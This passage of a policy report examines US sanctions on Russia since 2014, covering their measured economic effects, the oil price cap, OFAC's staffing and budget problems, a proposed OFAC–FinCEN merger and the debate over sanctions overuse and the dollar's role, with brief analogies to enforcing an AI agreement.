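Russian banks' foreign debt fell from $214 billion in March 2014 to $74 billion in September 2019. Korhonen reports that the banks found no replacement lenders elsewhere, because many international banks feared the US Treasury would blacklist them. Some of the fall may also have come from lower demand for loans in a weak economy.

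Mamonov and Pestova's data on about 300 syndicated loans, which several lenders make jointly, help separate the two explanations. After the 2014 sanctions, lending by syndicates that included a sanctioned bank fell 72 percent relative to lending by other syndicates, and the interest rates they charged rose 1.4 percentage points relative to the others' rates. If borrowers had simply wanted less money, interest rates should have fallen. The higher rates suggest that lenders had less to offer.

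### Losses at sanctioned companies

In *The Sword and the Shield* (2017), Ahn and Ludema studied how sanctions affected individual companies by comparing targeted companies with others in the same country and industry, before and after the sanctions. For example, if a sanctioned oil company's revenue fell by 40 percent while that of similar companies fell by 15 percent, they would attribute the 25-point difference to sanctions. The comparison largely removes the effect of the fall in oil prices, which affected both groups.

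On average, targeted companies lost about a quarter of their revenue, over half the value of their assets and a third of their employees, relative to companies that were not targeted. Subsidiaries in which a sanctioned company held only a minority stake suffered about as much as majority-owned ones, although the 50 percent rule did not cover them. This suggests that banks and suppliers over-complied.

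These averages do not isolate the effect of the debt limits. In a lecture also called *The Sword and the Shield*, Ahn (2022) counts 538 companies affected by US sanctions, of which only 232 faced sectoral sanctions. Many of the others were fully blocked or had links to a blocked person. The comparison also overstates the damage to Russia if customers moved from a sanctioned company to a rival, and understates it if foreign banks stopped dealing with the whole industry.

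Sanctions had no detectable effect on the revenue of companies that the Russian government had classed as strategic, and Ahn and Ludema think the government protected them with contracts, loans and tax breaks. Ahn estimates that sanctions cost the targeted companies $95 billion, or 4.2 percent of Russia's 2013 GDP, and that protecting the strategic ones cost another $77 billion. He was working at the State Department when he presented these figures, and he calls the $95 billion estimate a naive extrapolation.

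*Sanctions and Misallocation* (Nigmatulina, 2023) used data on more than 600,000 Russian firms and found that sanctioned firms gained 38 percent more capital than others, because government support more than made up for the sanctions. The two studies disagree about whether the average target lost, but both find that the Russian state shifted much of the cost onto others. Targeted sanctions are therefore less precise than they seem, because taxpayers and unprotected businesses may pay for a listed company's losses.

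### Separating sanctions from oil

The price of Russian crude fell by almost half between June 2014 and early 2015. Oil and gas accounted for about two-thirds of Russia's goods exports and half of federal tax revenue, so the economy would have struggled even without sanctions.

The IMF's *Cheaper Oil And Sanctions Weigh On Russia’s Growth Outlook* (2015) estimated that sanctions and Russia's retaliatory ban on Western food had initially cut Russian GDP by 1 to 1.5 percent. It estimated that the loss could reach 9 percent over the medium term, but warned that this figure came from a model and was very uncertain.

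Later estimates were much lower. Russia's economy grew by an average of 0.5 percent a year from 2014 to 2018, over 2 points slower than forecasters had expected in 2013. The IMF's *Russian Federation 2019 Article IV Consultation* (2019) attributes about 0.8 points of the yearly shortfall to sanctions and cheaper oil. BOFIT's *IMF Article IV consultation reiterates calls for Russia to maintain economic stability* (2019), a Bank of Finland summary, puts the share from sanctions at 0.2 points and the share from oil at 0.6. At that rate, sanctions cost Russia about 1 percent of GDP over five years. The government's spending cuts and high interest rates, which were partly a response to sanctions, took off another 0.3 points a year.

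Mamonov and Pestova used two methods to estimate the effect of sanctions. They looked for months when foreign credit became both scarcer and more expensive, which suggests that lenders were withdrawing, and they measured how the yields on Russia's dollar bonds moved around each American or European sanctions announcement. They estimate that financial sanctions reduced Russia's GDP by at most 0.8 percent over 2014–15, and all sanctions together by up to 3.2 percent. The larger figure is less secure because new sanctions often followed new fighting, which would have alarmed investors anyway. Estimates in other studies that Korhonen reviews range from no statistically significant effect to a loss of 1.5 percent of GDP per person.

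The sanctions therefore probably did modest damage to the Russian economy as a whole. The targeted companies could still have lost heavily, because some of their business went to competitors in Russia.

### Allied support and Russian preparations

Defenders of the 2014 design say its limits kept the allies together. The EU had to renew its sanctions every six months, and any member government could have refused, but none did. Even these narrow measures were expensive for Europe. Korhonen cites an estimate that the sanctioning countries lost about $42 billion in exports to Russia by the end of 2015, with EU members bearing more than 90 percent of the loss. A ban on Russian energy would have cost them far more and might have split the allies.

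Critics reply that mild sanctions led Russia to prepare for severe ones. After 2014 Russia reduced its public debt, held fewer dollars and developed ways to make payments with China, according to GAO's *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025). Mamonov and Pestova cite research showing that Russian banks began adjusting their foreign business before they were sanctioned, which may have weakened the 2017 measures. But not all of this was preparation, because Russia would have had to cut its budget deficit anyway after oil prices fell.

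The 2014 sanctions gave Russia eight years to prepare, but it prepared mainly for action by the United States. It moved reserves out of dollars but kept much of the money in euros, which left it exposed when Europe joined the freeze in 2022. European cooperation since 2014 probably made the joint freeze easier to arrange. An AI agreement that began with mild penalties might also win wider support, but it might give a violator time to stockpile chips and move its money.

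### The blocking of 2022

The United States abandoned much of its caution within a week of Russia's move into Ukraine in February 2022. It used a newer order, Executive Order 14024 of April 2021, whose directives are numbered separately from those of 2014. The main financial measures, as set out by the Federal Register (2022), National Law Review and Paul, Weiss' *The Biden Administration’s First Week of Sweeping Sanctions on Russia/Ukraine*, were:

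| Date | Target | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February | VEB, Promsvyazbank and 42 subsidiaries | Blocking |
| 24 February | VTB, Otkritie, Sovcombank and Novikombank | Blocking |
| 24 February | Sberbank and 25 subsidiaries | Loss of US correspondent accounts from 26 March |
| 24 February | 13 large companies | Ban on new shares and on new debt longer than 14 days |
| 28 February | Central bank, finance ministry and National Wealth Fund | Ban on transactions with US persons |

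Blocking is much harsher than a debt limit. If the bank in the earlier example had been VTB, a New York bank would now have to freeze the $1 billion repayment instead of passing it on to investors.

The government still made exceptions for energy. A general licence allowed energy payments through several of the sanctioned banks, and the government did not block Gazprombank, which handled European payments for Russian gas, until late 2024.

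The action against the central bank was the biggest change. A country's foreign reserves consist largely of bonds and deposits held in other countries, which its central bank can use to support the currency or pay for imports. When the United States, the EU and their partners forbade their banks to deal with Russia's central bank, the central bank could no longer use the reserves it held in those countries, though Russia still owns them. A Treasury analysis cited by GAO puts the immobilised assets at $280 billion, including some belonging to the National Wealth Fund, while Mamonov and Pestova give $311 billion, about half of the central bank's foreign assets.

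Russia's central bank limited the damage by raising interest rates and restricting the movement of money out of the country. Russia also earned enough from oil and gas in 2022 to keep paying for the war without the frozen reserves.

### The oil price cap

The Treasury feared that stopping Russian oil exports would push up prices worldwide, so it tried to reduce Russia's income without reducing its sales. From 5 December 2022, the G7 countries, the EU and Australia let their companies ship, insure or finance Russian crude only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. These companies dominated these services, which gave their governments some power over sales to countries such as India and China that had not joined the price cap.

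Suppose a tanker carries a million barrels of crude and the market price is $80 a barrel. If Russia uses a Greek ship and a British insurer, the price cap limits what it can charge to $60 million. If it uses a ship and insurer outside the coalition, it may get $75 million and pay an extra $5 million for transport, leaving $70 million. The cap therefore has less effect as Russia gains more such ships.

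Russia assembled a "shadow fleet" of tankers with hidden owners and often doubtful insurance. By December 2023 the price cap covered only about 30 percent of Russia's crude exports, compared with 83 percent in October 2022, according to Energy Department officials cited by GAO. The coalition began to enforce the cap more strictly in October 2023, and US officials say this raised Russia's shipping costs and helped buyers demand larger discounts. In September 2025 Britain and the EU lowered their cap to $47.60 a barrel.

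The price cap met its goal of keeping Russian oil on the market, since Russian production stayed fairly stable. Its effect on revenue is harder to measure. Energy Department officials told GAO that world oil prices, import bans and the general risk of handling Russian oil had affected Russia's revenue more than the cap had.

### GAO's estimate of the economic damage

GAO tried to estimate how Russia's economy would have developed without the events of 2022. It used synthetic control, which builds a stand-in for one country from a weighted average of others. Researchers choose the weights so that the stand-in resembles the real country before the event, then compare the two afterwards.

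In an invented example, a blend of 60 percent country A and 40 percent country B closely matches Russia before 2022. If A then grows by 5 percent and B by 2.5 percent, the blend grows by 4 percent. If Russia shrinks by 1 percent over the same period, the estimated effect is a loss of 5 percentage points of growth.

GAO started with 20 countries and matched them to Russia on averages for 2017–21, including growth, inflation, income per person, openness to trade and oil's share of GDP. The final blend consisted of Poland, Mexico, Azerbaijan, Saudi Arabia, Algeria and Sudan. GAO then repeated the exercise for other countries, as if they had been affected in 2022 instead of Russia. If many of them had shown gaps as large as Russia's, the result could easily have been chance.

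Russia's growth in 2022 was about 6 percentage points lower than the blend's, and its GDP per person was $584 lower, or about 5 percent of the earlier average. For 2023 and 2024, GAO found no statistically significant difference in growth. Even if Russia grew as fast as the blend in those years, it would not have made up the output it lost in 2022.

The 6 points include the effects of both the war and sanctions, and GAO says it could not separate them. The choice of countries may also make the loss look too large. Saudi Arabia, Algeria and Azerbaijan export oil or gas and gained from high prices in 2022, which the invasion had helped to raise. Without the invasion, the blend might have grown more slowly.

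GDP can also make a war economy look healthier than it is. Russia's military spending rose from 3.6 percent of GDP in 2021 to an estimated 7.1 percent in 2024, and a tank counts towards GDP even if it is destroyed at the front. Treasury's estimates of Russia's GDP shortfall also depend heavily on the latest data. In December 2023 the department put Russia's GDP 5 percent below its pre-invasion path, but four months later it put the gap for 2024 at just over 2 percent.

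Mamonov and Pestova had estimated a much larger loss of up to 12 percent from the 2022 sanctions. Their model used data that ended in 2018, so it could not fully account for how Russia had adapted since then or how its government would respond. Most of the 11 outside specialists GAO interviewed thought sanctions had hurt the economy without causing a major crisis.

### No targets to measure against

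GAO could not say whether this amount of damage counted as success, because the Treasury, State and Commerce departments had not set measurable targets for their aims. From nearly 300 press releases, along with rules and other documents, GAO identified three broad aims: weakening Russia's economy, hindering its war effort and punishing those responsible for the war or for human rights abuses.

OFAC's economists tracked Russian tax revenue, GDP and oil sales, and published a monthly summary on the price cap. But without a target, a 10 percent fall in oil revenue, for example, could be judged either a success or a failure. GAO suggested setting a target for the fall in oil revenue, or for a reduction in Russia's imports of the electronics and other goods it needs for weapons.

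Treasury officials objected that trade data are incomplete, commodity markets are volatile and foreign policy priorities change. These are good reasons to revise a target or treat the results cautiously, but not to go without a target. The Treasury and Commerce departments accepted GAO's recommendation, and the State Department partly accepted it. By then the State Department's economists had stopped analysing the sanctions, after emergency money for staff ran short.

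### Rosneft, Lukoil and the 2026 waivers

In October 2025, a month after GAO published its study, OFAC blocked Russia's two largest oil companies, Rosneft and Lukoil. Rosneft had been under the debt limits since July 2014, but foreigners could still buy its oil. A U.S. Treasury notice lists Rosneft subsidiaries under both the 2014 order and Executive Order 14024, and warns of secondary sanctions on those who deal with them. A refinery in India or a bank in China now had to consider that risk even if the trade involved no Western ship or insurer. The main gap in the price cap had been that it did not cover such trades.

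Oil was much cheaper in late 2025 than in 2022, so the United States could more easily risk losing some Russian supply. The risk grew in 2026, when the US war with Iran, another sanctioned oil exporter, disrupted exports from the Gulf. The United States then eased the pressure on Russia by issuing waivers for Russian oil carried by sea.

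## Staff, budget and workload at OFAC since 2014

Officials at the agencies that run US sanctions told GAO that the Russia programmes had greatly increased their workload because the rules were demanding and Russia was closely tied to the world economy. Congress gave OFAC more money and posts, but OFAC could not fill the posts nearly as fast as Congress authorised them.

### Empty posts

GAO's 2020 study measures OFAC's staff in full-time equivalents, so two half-time employees count as one. A US fiscal year begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year.

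| Start of fiscal year | Authorised posts | Filled | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 173 | 163 | 10 (6%) |
| 2020 | 259 | 204 | 55 (21%) |

OFAC's budget grew by 58 percent between fiscal 2014 and 2019, from $29.7 million to $46.8 million after adjusting for inflation, while the number of filled posts rose by about a quarter. Over six years the office gained 86 posts but only 41 people. It began every year in between with 34 to 58 posts empty, so the gap was more than a short delay in hiring after a burst of new funding.

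OFAC gave most of the new posts to its Office of Global Targeting, which investigates possible targets, although the shortages were worse in some other jobs.

| Job | Posts at start of fiscal 2020 | Empty |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions investigators | 62 | 13 (21%) |
| Licensing officers | 25 | 9 (36%) |
| Enforcement officers | 18 | 3 (17%) |
| Policy analysts | 15 | 2 (13%) |
| Compliance officers | 14 | 6 (43%) |

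Suppose, with invented figures, that a licensing officer can decide 200 applications a year and that OFAC receives 5,000. A full team of 25 can keep up. With nine posts empty, the other 16 officers decide 3,200 applications and have 1,800 left at the end of the year. Anyone who applies then will wait almost seven months for a decision. A shortage of licensing officers makes sanctions harsher than the government intended because it holds up trade that OFAC would have allowed, whereas a shortage of investigators means fewer listings.

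### Why OFAC struggled to hire

Officials partly blamed slow security clearances. Investigators need a top-secret clearance because they read secret intelligence. In February 2019 the government had a backlog of about 565,000 background investigations, and applicants could easily find other work while they waited.

OFAC also competed for staff with intelligence agencies that had direct-hire authority, which lets an agency advertise a job and appoint any qualified applicant without ranking candidates or giving preference to veterans. OFAC had only a share in an exemption that let TFI fill up to 100 posts outside the usual competition rules. In August 2019 Treasury managers said they were not seeking direct-hire authority for OFAC, but by December they had changed their minds.

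The third problem was private-sector pay. OFAC's success makes this worse, because large penalties lead banks to hire people who understand sanctions, and OFAC is an obvious place to find them. Senior officials leave too. Levey went to HSBC, and FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, agreed to become Citigroup's global head of sanctions in October 2026 after more than 25 years at the Justice and Treasury departments, according to Law360's *FinCEN's Gacki To Join Citi As Global Head Of Sanctions*. The government still gets some benefit from former officials' experience when they help banks comply, but they no longer investigate targets or write the rules.

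OFAC began a study of its staffing needs in fiscal 2019. The official in charge left that October, and OFAC postponed the first recommendations from December to March.

The State Department's sanctions office was in a worse position than OFAC. It lost more than a third of its staff during fiscal 2019 and began the next year with over half of its 21 posts empty. OFAC consults the State Department on most designations, so vacancies there can delay OFAC's work. A body enforcing an AI agreement would face similar staffing problems and also have to compete with AI companies for people who understand chips and computing.

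### TFI's growth since 2020

More recent budget documents give a staff total for TFI but no separate figure for OFAC. According to the Treasury Department's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2025*, the main TFI account pays for OFAC, the intelligence office (OIA), the policy office (TFFC) and the under secretary's office, while FinCEN has its own budget. FinCEN's separate budget probably explains why the Treasury says that TFI has over 1,000 employees when the account covers only about 700.

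The table adds later figures from the Treasury Department's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*. Dollar amounts are not adjusted for inflation.

| Fiscal year | TFI staff (full-time equivalents) | Money from Congress | New or changed sanctions programmes | Regulations published within four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 516 | $169.7 million | 7 | 67% |
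| 2021 | 559 | $175.0 million | 8 | 25% |
| 2022 | 594 | $195.2 million | 11 | 0% |
| 2023 | 590 | $216.1 million | 2 | 0% |
| 2024 | 690 | $226.9 million | 3 | 75% |
| 2025 | 708 | $227.8 million | 4 | 75% |

OFAC's 204 employees at the start of fiscal 2020 made up about 40 percent of TFI's staff for that year. If OFAC had kept that share, it would have had about 280 employees in 2025. This is a rough guess, because OIA may have received more of the new posts.

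Congress provided $237.7 million for 2026, and the Treasury has requested $252.9 million for 2027. Only about $0.1 million of the increase would go to pay and benefits, compared with $10.6 million for intelligence computer systems and $3.7 million for OFAC's case system. The request includes six new posts, none of them at OFAC. Two are for specialists who process security clearances, and the Treasury warns that hiring will slow without them.

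### Emergency money for Russia

These figures leave out the emergency money that Congress provided after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Treasury committed $36.6 million of it to sanctions work, according to GAO's study of the Russia programmes. The money paid for contractors, databases, equipment and 21 full-time equivalents working on Russia and Ukraine. By the end of September 2024 this funding had expired or the Treasury had committed all of it. If the Treasury then moved those employees to its regular budget, about a fifth of TFI's apparent growth in 2024 consisted of people who already worked there.

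The State Department depended more heavily on temporary emergency funding, which let it expand quickly. In January 2025 its economic bureau had 78 contractors working on Russia sanctions, who researched targets and tracked ships that might be evading the rules. Their funding was due to expire in September 2025, but sanctions need upkeep for as long as they last. The bureau had warned in July 2024 that it would have to stop most of its sanctions work without such funding, but it had no contingency plan.

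### Measuring the workload

OFAC's staffing figures are hard to interpret without a reliable measure of its workload. The Treasury says the yearly rate of new sanctions has risen by more than 1,000 percent since the attacks of 2001. Zerden and Lyngaas apply the same percentage to the number of sanctions programmes over the past 20 years. That is implausible, because 45 sets of regulations are in force today, and growth on that scale would mean there were only about four programmes at the start of the period, when the United States already had several for drugs and terrorism alone.

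GAO found a weakness in each of the obvious measures of OFAC's workload. Some listings take far longer than others, and a count of them omits investigations that OFAC abandons. A new programme may transform the workload, as Russia's did, or create almost no work, and a count of programmes omits the documents OFAC drafts for those the President never approves. Average waiting times for licences combine routine requests with complicated ones that take months, and a large fine does not necessarily require more work than a small one.

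Counts of new designations can be a misleading measure of OFAC's workload. By early 2024, TFI had issued more than 2,500 Russia-related designations in about two years. In 2025 OFAC sanctioned about 1,300 people and organisations across all its programmes, which suggests a slower pace, but it also had to dismantle the Syria programme that year. Removing and correcting entries takes time too. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Announces Fourth Round of Sanctions Modernization Actions* reports that a recent clean-up removed or updated over 1,100 listings.

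The cost of each programme is also unknown. For its reports to Congress, OFAC asks other agencies to estimate the hours their staff spent on a national emergency and multiply them by hourly pay. The State Department reported no specific spending on its programme against weapons of mass destruction because it treated the work as part of its employees' normal duties. GAO also found that agencies used inconsistent methods to estimate their spending on sanctions against drug traffickers. These reports would therefore be a poor basis for estimating the cost of enforcing an AI agreement.

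### Late regulations and an ageing case system

OFAC aims to publish 75 percent of its regulatory documents within four months of the executive order or law that requires them, but it published none on time in 2022 or 2023. In the meantime, businesses had to rely on the order itself and whatever guidance OFAC had issued. Yet between 2021 and 2025 OFAC released at least 98 percent of its listings on time and without errors. It seems to have prioritized listings over regulations.

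The punctuality of OFAC's regulations recovered in 2024, when TFI had 96 more full-time equivalents and far fewer new programmes than in 2022. The drop in new programmes cannot fully explain the recovery, because there were only two in 2023 and the regulations were still late. OFAC may still have been working through the backlog from 2022.

OFAC also published its reports on licences to export food and medicine late. These reports include its processing times. It released the figures for January to September 2018 in November 2019. A report covering the two years to September 2016 appeared almost three years after that period ended.

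Old software adds to the delays. The Treasury says that OASIS, OFAC's case management system, is nearing the end of its useful life and can no longer keep up. It also says that maintaining old systems and paying for fixed services consume most of OFAC's technology budget. In April 2025 OFAC began developing a replacement called STARS. The Treasury wants it to handle classified and unclassified cases, automate parts of licensing and enforcement, and use AI in some tasks. The plan covers three years.

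The Treasury has a reason to exaggerate the problem when it asks Congress for money, but the inspector general's auditors found incomplete case files, which supports its argument. A better system could prompt staff to complete the files, though it would help them less in deciding whether a shipping agent knew what it was carrying.

### John Hurley's departure

TFI also lost its leader, Under Secretary John Hurley, in 2026. The Senate had confirmed Hurley, a former hedge fund executive, in July 2025. Before his confirmation hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote a letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, questioning his lack of experience with sanctions and illicit finance.

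According to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s sanctions chief poised to leave after Bessent tension* (2026), anonymous sources said in February 2026 that Hurley would leave after months of tension with Treasury Secretary Bessent over the tactics and targets of sanctions. Several said disputes within the department had grown as some of President Trump's advisers sought to sanction political opponents, including foreign judicial officials and international institutions. Some career staff worried about diplomatic damage, while others thought the measures fitted the administration's strategy. A senior official denied any rift and said Hurley was discussing an ambassadorship.

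The *Washington Post* gave a different reason ten days later. According to *US AML/CFT Chief Resigns* (2026), a MoneyLaundering.com news item, the *Post* reported that Hurley had told associates he would resign because officials had ignored his objections to monitoring the transactions of Somali residents in Minnesota. He had reportedly warned Bessent privately that the monitoring raised privacy problems.

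O'Donoghue's *US AFC chief remains in situ* quotes a Treasury source who called the story "fake" and said an ambassadorship would be a promotion. Hurley said anyone who doubted his support for the administration's efforts was "either uninformed or malicious", and praised his staff's work against fraud in Minnesota. On 25 June he appeared before a Senate committee as the nominee for ambassador to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (*Statement of John Hurley* (2026)).

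The nomination confirms the talk of an ambassadorship but does not show why he left, since an administration can offer such a post to reward an official or to remove one quietly. Both of the reported disputes could also have happened. Executive Gov later listed Gene Lange as performing the under secretary's duties. By then Bessent had also lost a deputy secretary and two chiefs of staff, so the turnover extended beyond TFI.

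### The sanctions economics unit

When OFAC listed Rusal in 2018, it had to revise its licences repeatedly to limit the damage to the aluminium trade. In April 2023 the Treasury created a unit that could help avoid such mistakes. Its economists would study a target's markets and finances, estimate who else sanctions would hurt, and suggest ways to reduce that harm. Afterwards they would compare the results with their predictions and keep a record for later cases. OFAC did not normally recruit people with these skills, and OIA could not handle requests for economic analysis in a crisis.

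For fiscal 2025, the Treasury requested $2.1 million and seven more posts for the unit, by then called the Sanctions Economic Analysis Division. Congress gave TFI as a whole about $2.8 million less than requested. The Treasury Department's *Congressional Budget Justification FY 2026* requests increases for intelligence and its computer network but does not repeat the request for economists.

Lyngaas, who founded and led the division, and Zerden argue that it lacked its own budget, enough authority, and independence from the offices it advised. Lyngaas has a personal stake in how people judge the division, but the budget requests support the point about money. Zerden and Lyngaas also point out that other Treasury offices, which have no national security responsibilities, had to do the economic analysis for the Russian oil price cap. They quote Justin Muzinich, a former deputy Treasury secretary,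 who doubts that TFI is equipped to analyse the economic links involved in a clash between great powers. Sanctions on a major Chinese AI developer or its bank would require that kind of analysis.

### The plan to merge OFAC and FinCEN

In June 2026 Zerden and Lyngaas proposed combining OFAC, FinCEN and TFFC's policy staff in a single bureau. OIA would stay separate because it has its own legal powers. A chief economist with the rank of assistant secretary would advise all the offices and report directly to the under secretary. Their model is the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which has about 50 economists with doctorates and a senior official who represents the economists' views.

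They would also add an office for removing names from the sanctions list and an independent ombudsman for privacy and civil liberties. An ombudsman might have formally heard Hurley's reported concerns about Minnesota. The Treasury's offices for screening foreign investment would move into the new organisation. The Secret Service might eventually return from the Department of Homeland Security, which would give the Treasury back some of the criminal investigators it lost in 2003.

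The main argument for the merger is that the offices already do similar work. OFAC and FinCEN have taken parallel enforcement actions since 2022, and in April 2026 they jointly proposed rules for stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value. Managers of a single bureau could move enforcement officers between sanctions and money-laundering cases as priorities changed, and banks would have fewer offices to deal with.

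But a merger might save little on sanctions, since FinCEN's sanctions work amounted to only two full-time posts in 2019. It would not speed up security clearances or raise salaries, and it would take up managers' time while it was under way. FinCEN also needs banks to report their suspicions frankly, and they may write less if the bureau that receives the reports can also fine them for sanctions violations. This objection has limits, because FinCEN can already fine banks and OFAC's investigators can already use the reports.

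The merger could also conflict with international standards, which expect a country's financial intelligence unit to be operationally independent. Zerden and Lyngaas say the merger would not affect US compliance with the Financial Action Task Force's rules, but compliance would probably depend on how much control FinCEN's analysts kept over their own work.

The case for a chief economist is stronger, because the post would fill a specific gap and would not depend on the merger. Both changes would need legislation.

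## The 2021 Treasury review and the argument over sanctions overuse

More staff and a better structure would let the Treasury run more sanctions, but some of its own leaders have worried that it uses them too much. Jacob Lew gave the best-known warning on 30 March 2016, during his last year as Treasury Secretary.

In *Remarks of Secretary Lew on the Evolution of Sanctions*, Lew said of sanctions that "it is a mistake to think that they are low-cost". He warned that if they made American finance too complicated or unpredictable, foreigners might move their transactions elsewhere. The United States would then lose business and some of its power to punish people by cutting them off from its financial system. Lew was most worried about secondary sanctions, which even close allies saw as an attempt to impose American foreign policy on them. He wanted to use these only against severe threats, with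 international consensus, and after ordinary sanctions had fallen short.

Lew defended sanctions as well as criticising their misuse. He credited them with bringing Iran to the negotiating table. He also had an agreement to protect, because the United States had lifted its nuclear sanctions on Iran ten weeks earlier. He expected any shift away from the dollar to take years, since no existing alternative could fully replace American markets.

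### The October 2021 review

The Biden administration reviewed the Treasury's sanctions during its first year and published the results on 18 October 2021. The number of sanctioned parties had risen from 912 in 2000 to 9,421 in 2021, according to Morrison Foerster's *No Surprises, But Fascinating Statistics on the Growth of Sanctions*. Over the same period, OFAC made more than 12,000 designations and removed nearly 3,000 names. The number of laws and executive orders authorising sanctions grew from 69 to 176.

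The U.S. Treasury's *The Treasury 2021 Sanctions Review* (2021) makes five recommendations. The table sets them beside some of what the government did later.

| Recommendation | Later developments |
|---|---|
| Tie sanctions to a clear policy objective | In 2025 the agencies running the Russia sanctions still had no measurable targets |
| Coordinate with allies where possible | Allies jointly froze Russia's reserves in 2022, but in 2026 the United States gave other governments deadlines for acting against Iran |
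| Limit unintended economic, political and humanitarian harm | The Treasury added humanitarian licences in 2022 and a sanctions economics unit in 2023, but suspended some Iran licences in 2026 |
| Make sanctions easy to understand, enforce and adapt | OFAC published none of its regulations on time in 2022 or 2023, but opened an online removal portal in 2026 |
| Invest in staff and technology | TFI grew by about a quarter between fiscal 2021 and 2025, but OFAC only began replacing its case system in April 2025 |

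To apply the first recommendation, officials were supposed to ask five questions before proposing a sanction: whether it served a clear objective within a wider strategy, whether it was the right tool, whom else it might hurt, whether allies would join, and whether people could understand, enforce and reverse it.

The Treasury did not assess each of its 37 programmes, and it left out the State Department's separate sanctions powers, visa restrictions and export controls. It also did not discuss secondary sanctions, although it quoted Lew's advice not to "reach for sanctions too lightly". It described four successes, including the dismantling of the Cali cartel, but no failures. It warned that adversaries and some allies were already using the dollar less, but did not estimate how much of the decline was due to sanctions. Akin Gump's *Treasury Publishes U.S. Sanctions Policy Review and Framework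 for Future Action* points out that the review made no immediate or concrete changes to existing programmes.

Some Treasury staff had wanted to go further. In the summer of 2021, five of them drafted a plan of about 40 pages to restructure the sanctions system, according to a *Washington Post* investigation that Drezner quotes in *The Washington Post's Big Take on Economic Sanctions*. People familiar with the draft told the *Post* that by October it "had dwindled to eight pages" and kept only the weakest proposals, according to a passage reproduced by Black Agenda Report, a site hostile to US sanctions. These people may have lost the argument, but the published review is short and commits the government to little.

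The review did not slow the growth of sanctions. The government was already replacing old programmes with new ones. In 2021 it ended its programme on Burundi, created one on Ethiopia and revived one on Burma, according to the think tank CNAS (2022). Russia invaded Ukraine four months after the review came out. By July 2026 the Treasury's lists had more than 17,000 names, according to *US Treasury trims 84 people, firms from its sanctions list* (Shalal, 2026).

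### The overuse argument

Critics who think this growth is dangerous argue roughly as follows:

1. Sanctions are cheap to impose, costly to lift and seldom assessed, so they accumulate.
2. Each use gives the targets, and other countries that fear they could be next, a reason to find ways of paying without dollars or American banks.
3. As these alternatives grow, being cut off from American finance hurts less.

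If all this is true, sanctions imposed today use up some of the power that the United States will need later.

There is good evidence that sanctions accumulate. A President can start a programme without a vote in Congress, and banks pay for most of the screening. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) argues that sanctions seem nearly free only because their costs are hidden. European exporters, for example, bore most of the trade losses from the 2014 Russia sanctions, but these losses do not appear in the Treasury's budget.

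A President who lifts sanctions gives up a bargaining tool and may look weak, while one who leaves them in place rarely has to explain why. In *How four US presidents unleashed economic warfare across the globe*, a reprint of the *Post* investigation, Stein and Cocco report that the United States imposes three times as many sanctions as the next most active government or organisation, and they call sanctions an "almost reflexive" weapon.

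The US government can act quickly when it wants to, as it did when it ended the Syria programme in 2025, but it ended that programme after Syria's government had fallen. It rarely knows whether its sanctions are working, and it set no measurable targets even for its sanctions on Russia.

Sanctions targets look for alternatives to the dollar. Iran sells its oil mainly for yuan, and by 2024 Russian officials said that more than 90 percent of Russia's trade with China was in roubles and yuan.

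But trading in other currencies does not put a country out of the Treasury's reach. In December 2023 President Biden threatened secondary sanctions on foreign banks that helped Russia's arms industry. Many of the Chinese banks Russia relied on then delayed or refused its payments, including those in yuan, because they did not want to lose their own dollar accounts.

### The dollar's share of reserves and payments

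Sanctions would lose much of their power only if countries that are not under sanctions also used the dollar less. Suppose half of the world's payments are in dollars, and sanctioned states make 3 percent of all payments and use dollars as often as everyone else. If they stopped using dollars, the dollar's share would fall only from 50 to 48.5 percent.

Central banks' reserves are one sign of whether other countries are moving away from the dollar. The dollar made up about 71 percent of the world's foreign exchange reserves in 2000 and about 65 percent when Lew spoke. *US Dollar Reserves, US-Iran War +1 Month*, an Econbrowser blog post based on IMF data, puts its share at 57.1 percent in early 2026. But the share had already fallen to about 62 percent by 2010, before the United States imposed its harshest sanctions on Iran or any of its large programmes on Russia, which makes the decline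 weaker evidence for the overuse argument.

Some changes in the dollar's share of reserves also reflect only exchange rates. Suppose a central bank holds $60 billion and euros worth $40 billion, so that 60 percent of its reserves are in dollars. If the euro then rises by 10 percent against the dollar, the euros become worth $44 billion and the dollar's share falls to 57.7 percent, although the bank has not sold anything. *Dollar’s Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter* (Kwende, Nephew and Sánchez-Muñoz, 2025), an analysis on the IMF's blog, attributes nearly all of the fall in the dollar's share in the second quarter of 2025 to exchange rates.

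The share rose from 56.4 to 57.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026, when the war with Iran began, but this increase is too small to mean much. Bursa's *The US dollar continues to dominate central bank foreign exchange reserves* gives 56.8 percent for the end of 2025, so published figures for that date differ by more than half the increase.

Most of the money that left the dollar did not go into yuan. Bursa reports that only 2 percent of reserves are in yuan, down from a peak in 2022, even though that year's freeze on Russia's central bank might have been expected to make the yuan more attractive. China's limits on moving money out of the country make the yuan a poor emergency reserve. Euros make up 20.2 percent of reserves, but they give little protection to a government that fears Western sanctions, because the EU froze Russia's reserves too.

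Gold, which these currency shares exclude, is a more serious alternative. A government that stores gold at home does not depend on a foreign bank to release it. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2024, about twice their average in the previous decade. Fear of sanctions probably explains some of these purchases, though inflation and a rising gold price also made gold attractive. Gold stores wealth well, but a company cannot easily pay a supplier with it.

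The dollar remains dominant in payments. In 2025 it was on one side of almost nine in ten currency trades and accounted for roughly half the value of payments sent over SWIFT. The SWIFT figures leave out much of the trade relevant to sanctions, because sanctioned banks often have to use other channels.

The overuse argument is therefore strongest for countries already under heavy sanctions, which have fewer dollar assets left to freeze. There is much less evidence that other countries are leaving the dollar because of sanctions. But this could change faster than past figures suggest. Companies use the dollar largely because their customers and suppliers do, so the first to leave gain little, but leaving would become easier as more companies did.

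### Small targets and large ones

Defenders of sanctions reply that most designations are too small to affect the dollar. In October 2026, for example, OFAC listed an employee of a law firm in Panama and Greece that the Treasury accuses of setting up front companies for Iranian oil tankers, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 21, 2026* (2026). No finance ministry is likely to move its reserves over that listing. Stein and Cocco's finding that the United States targets a third of all nations is also less striking than it sounds, because it includes countries where the sanctions apply only to particular people or companies.

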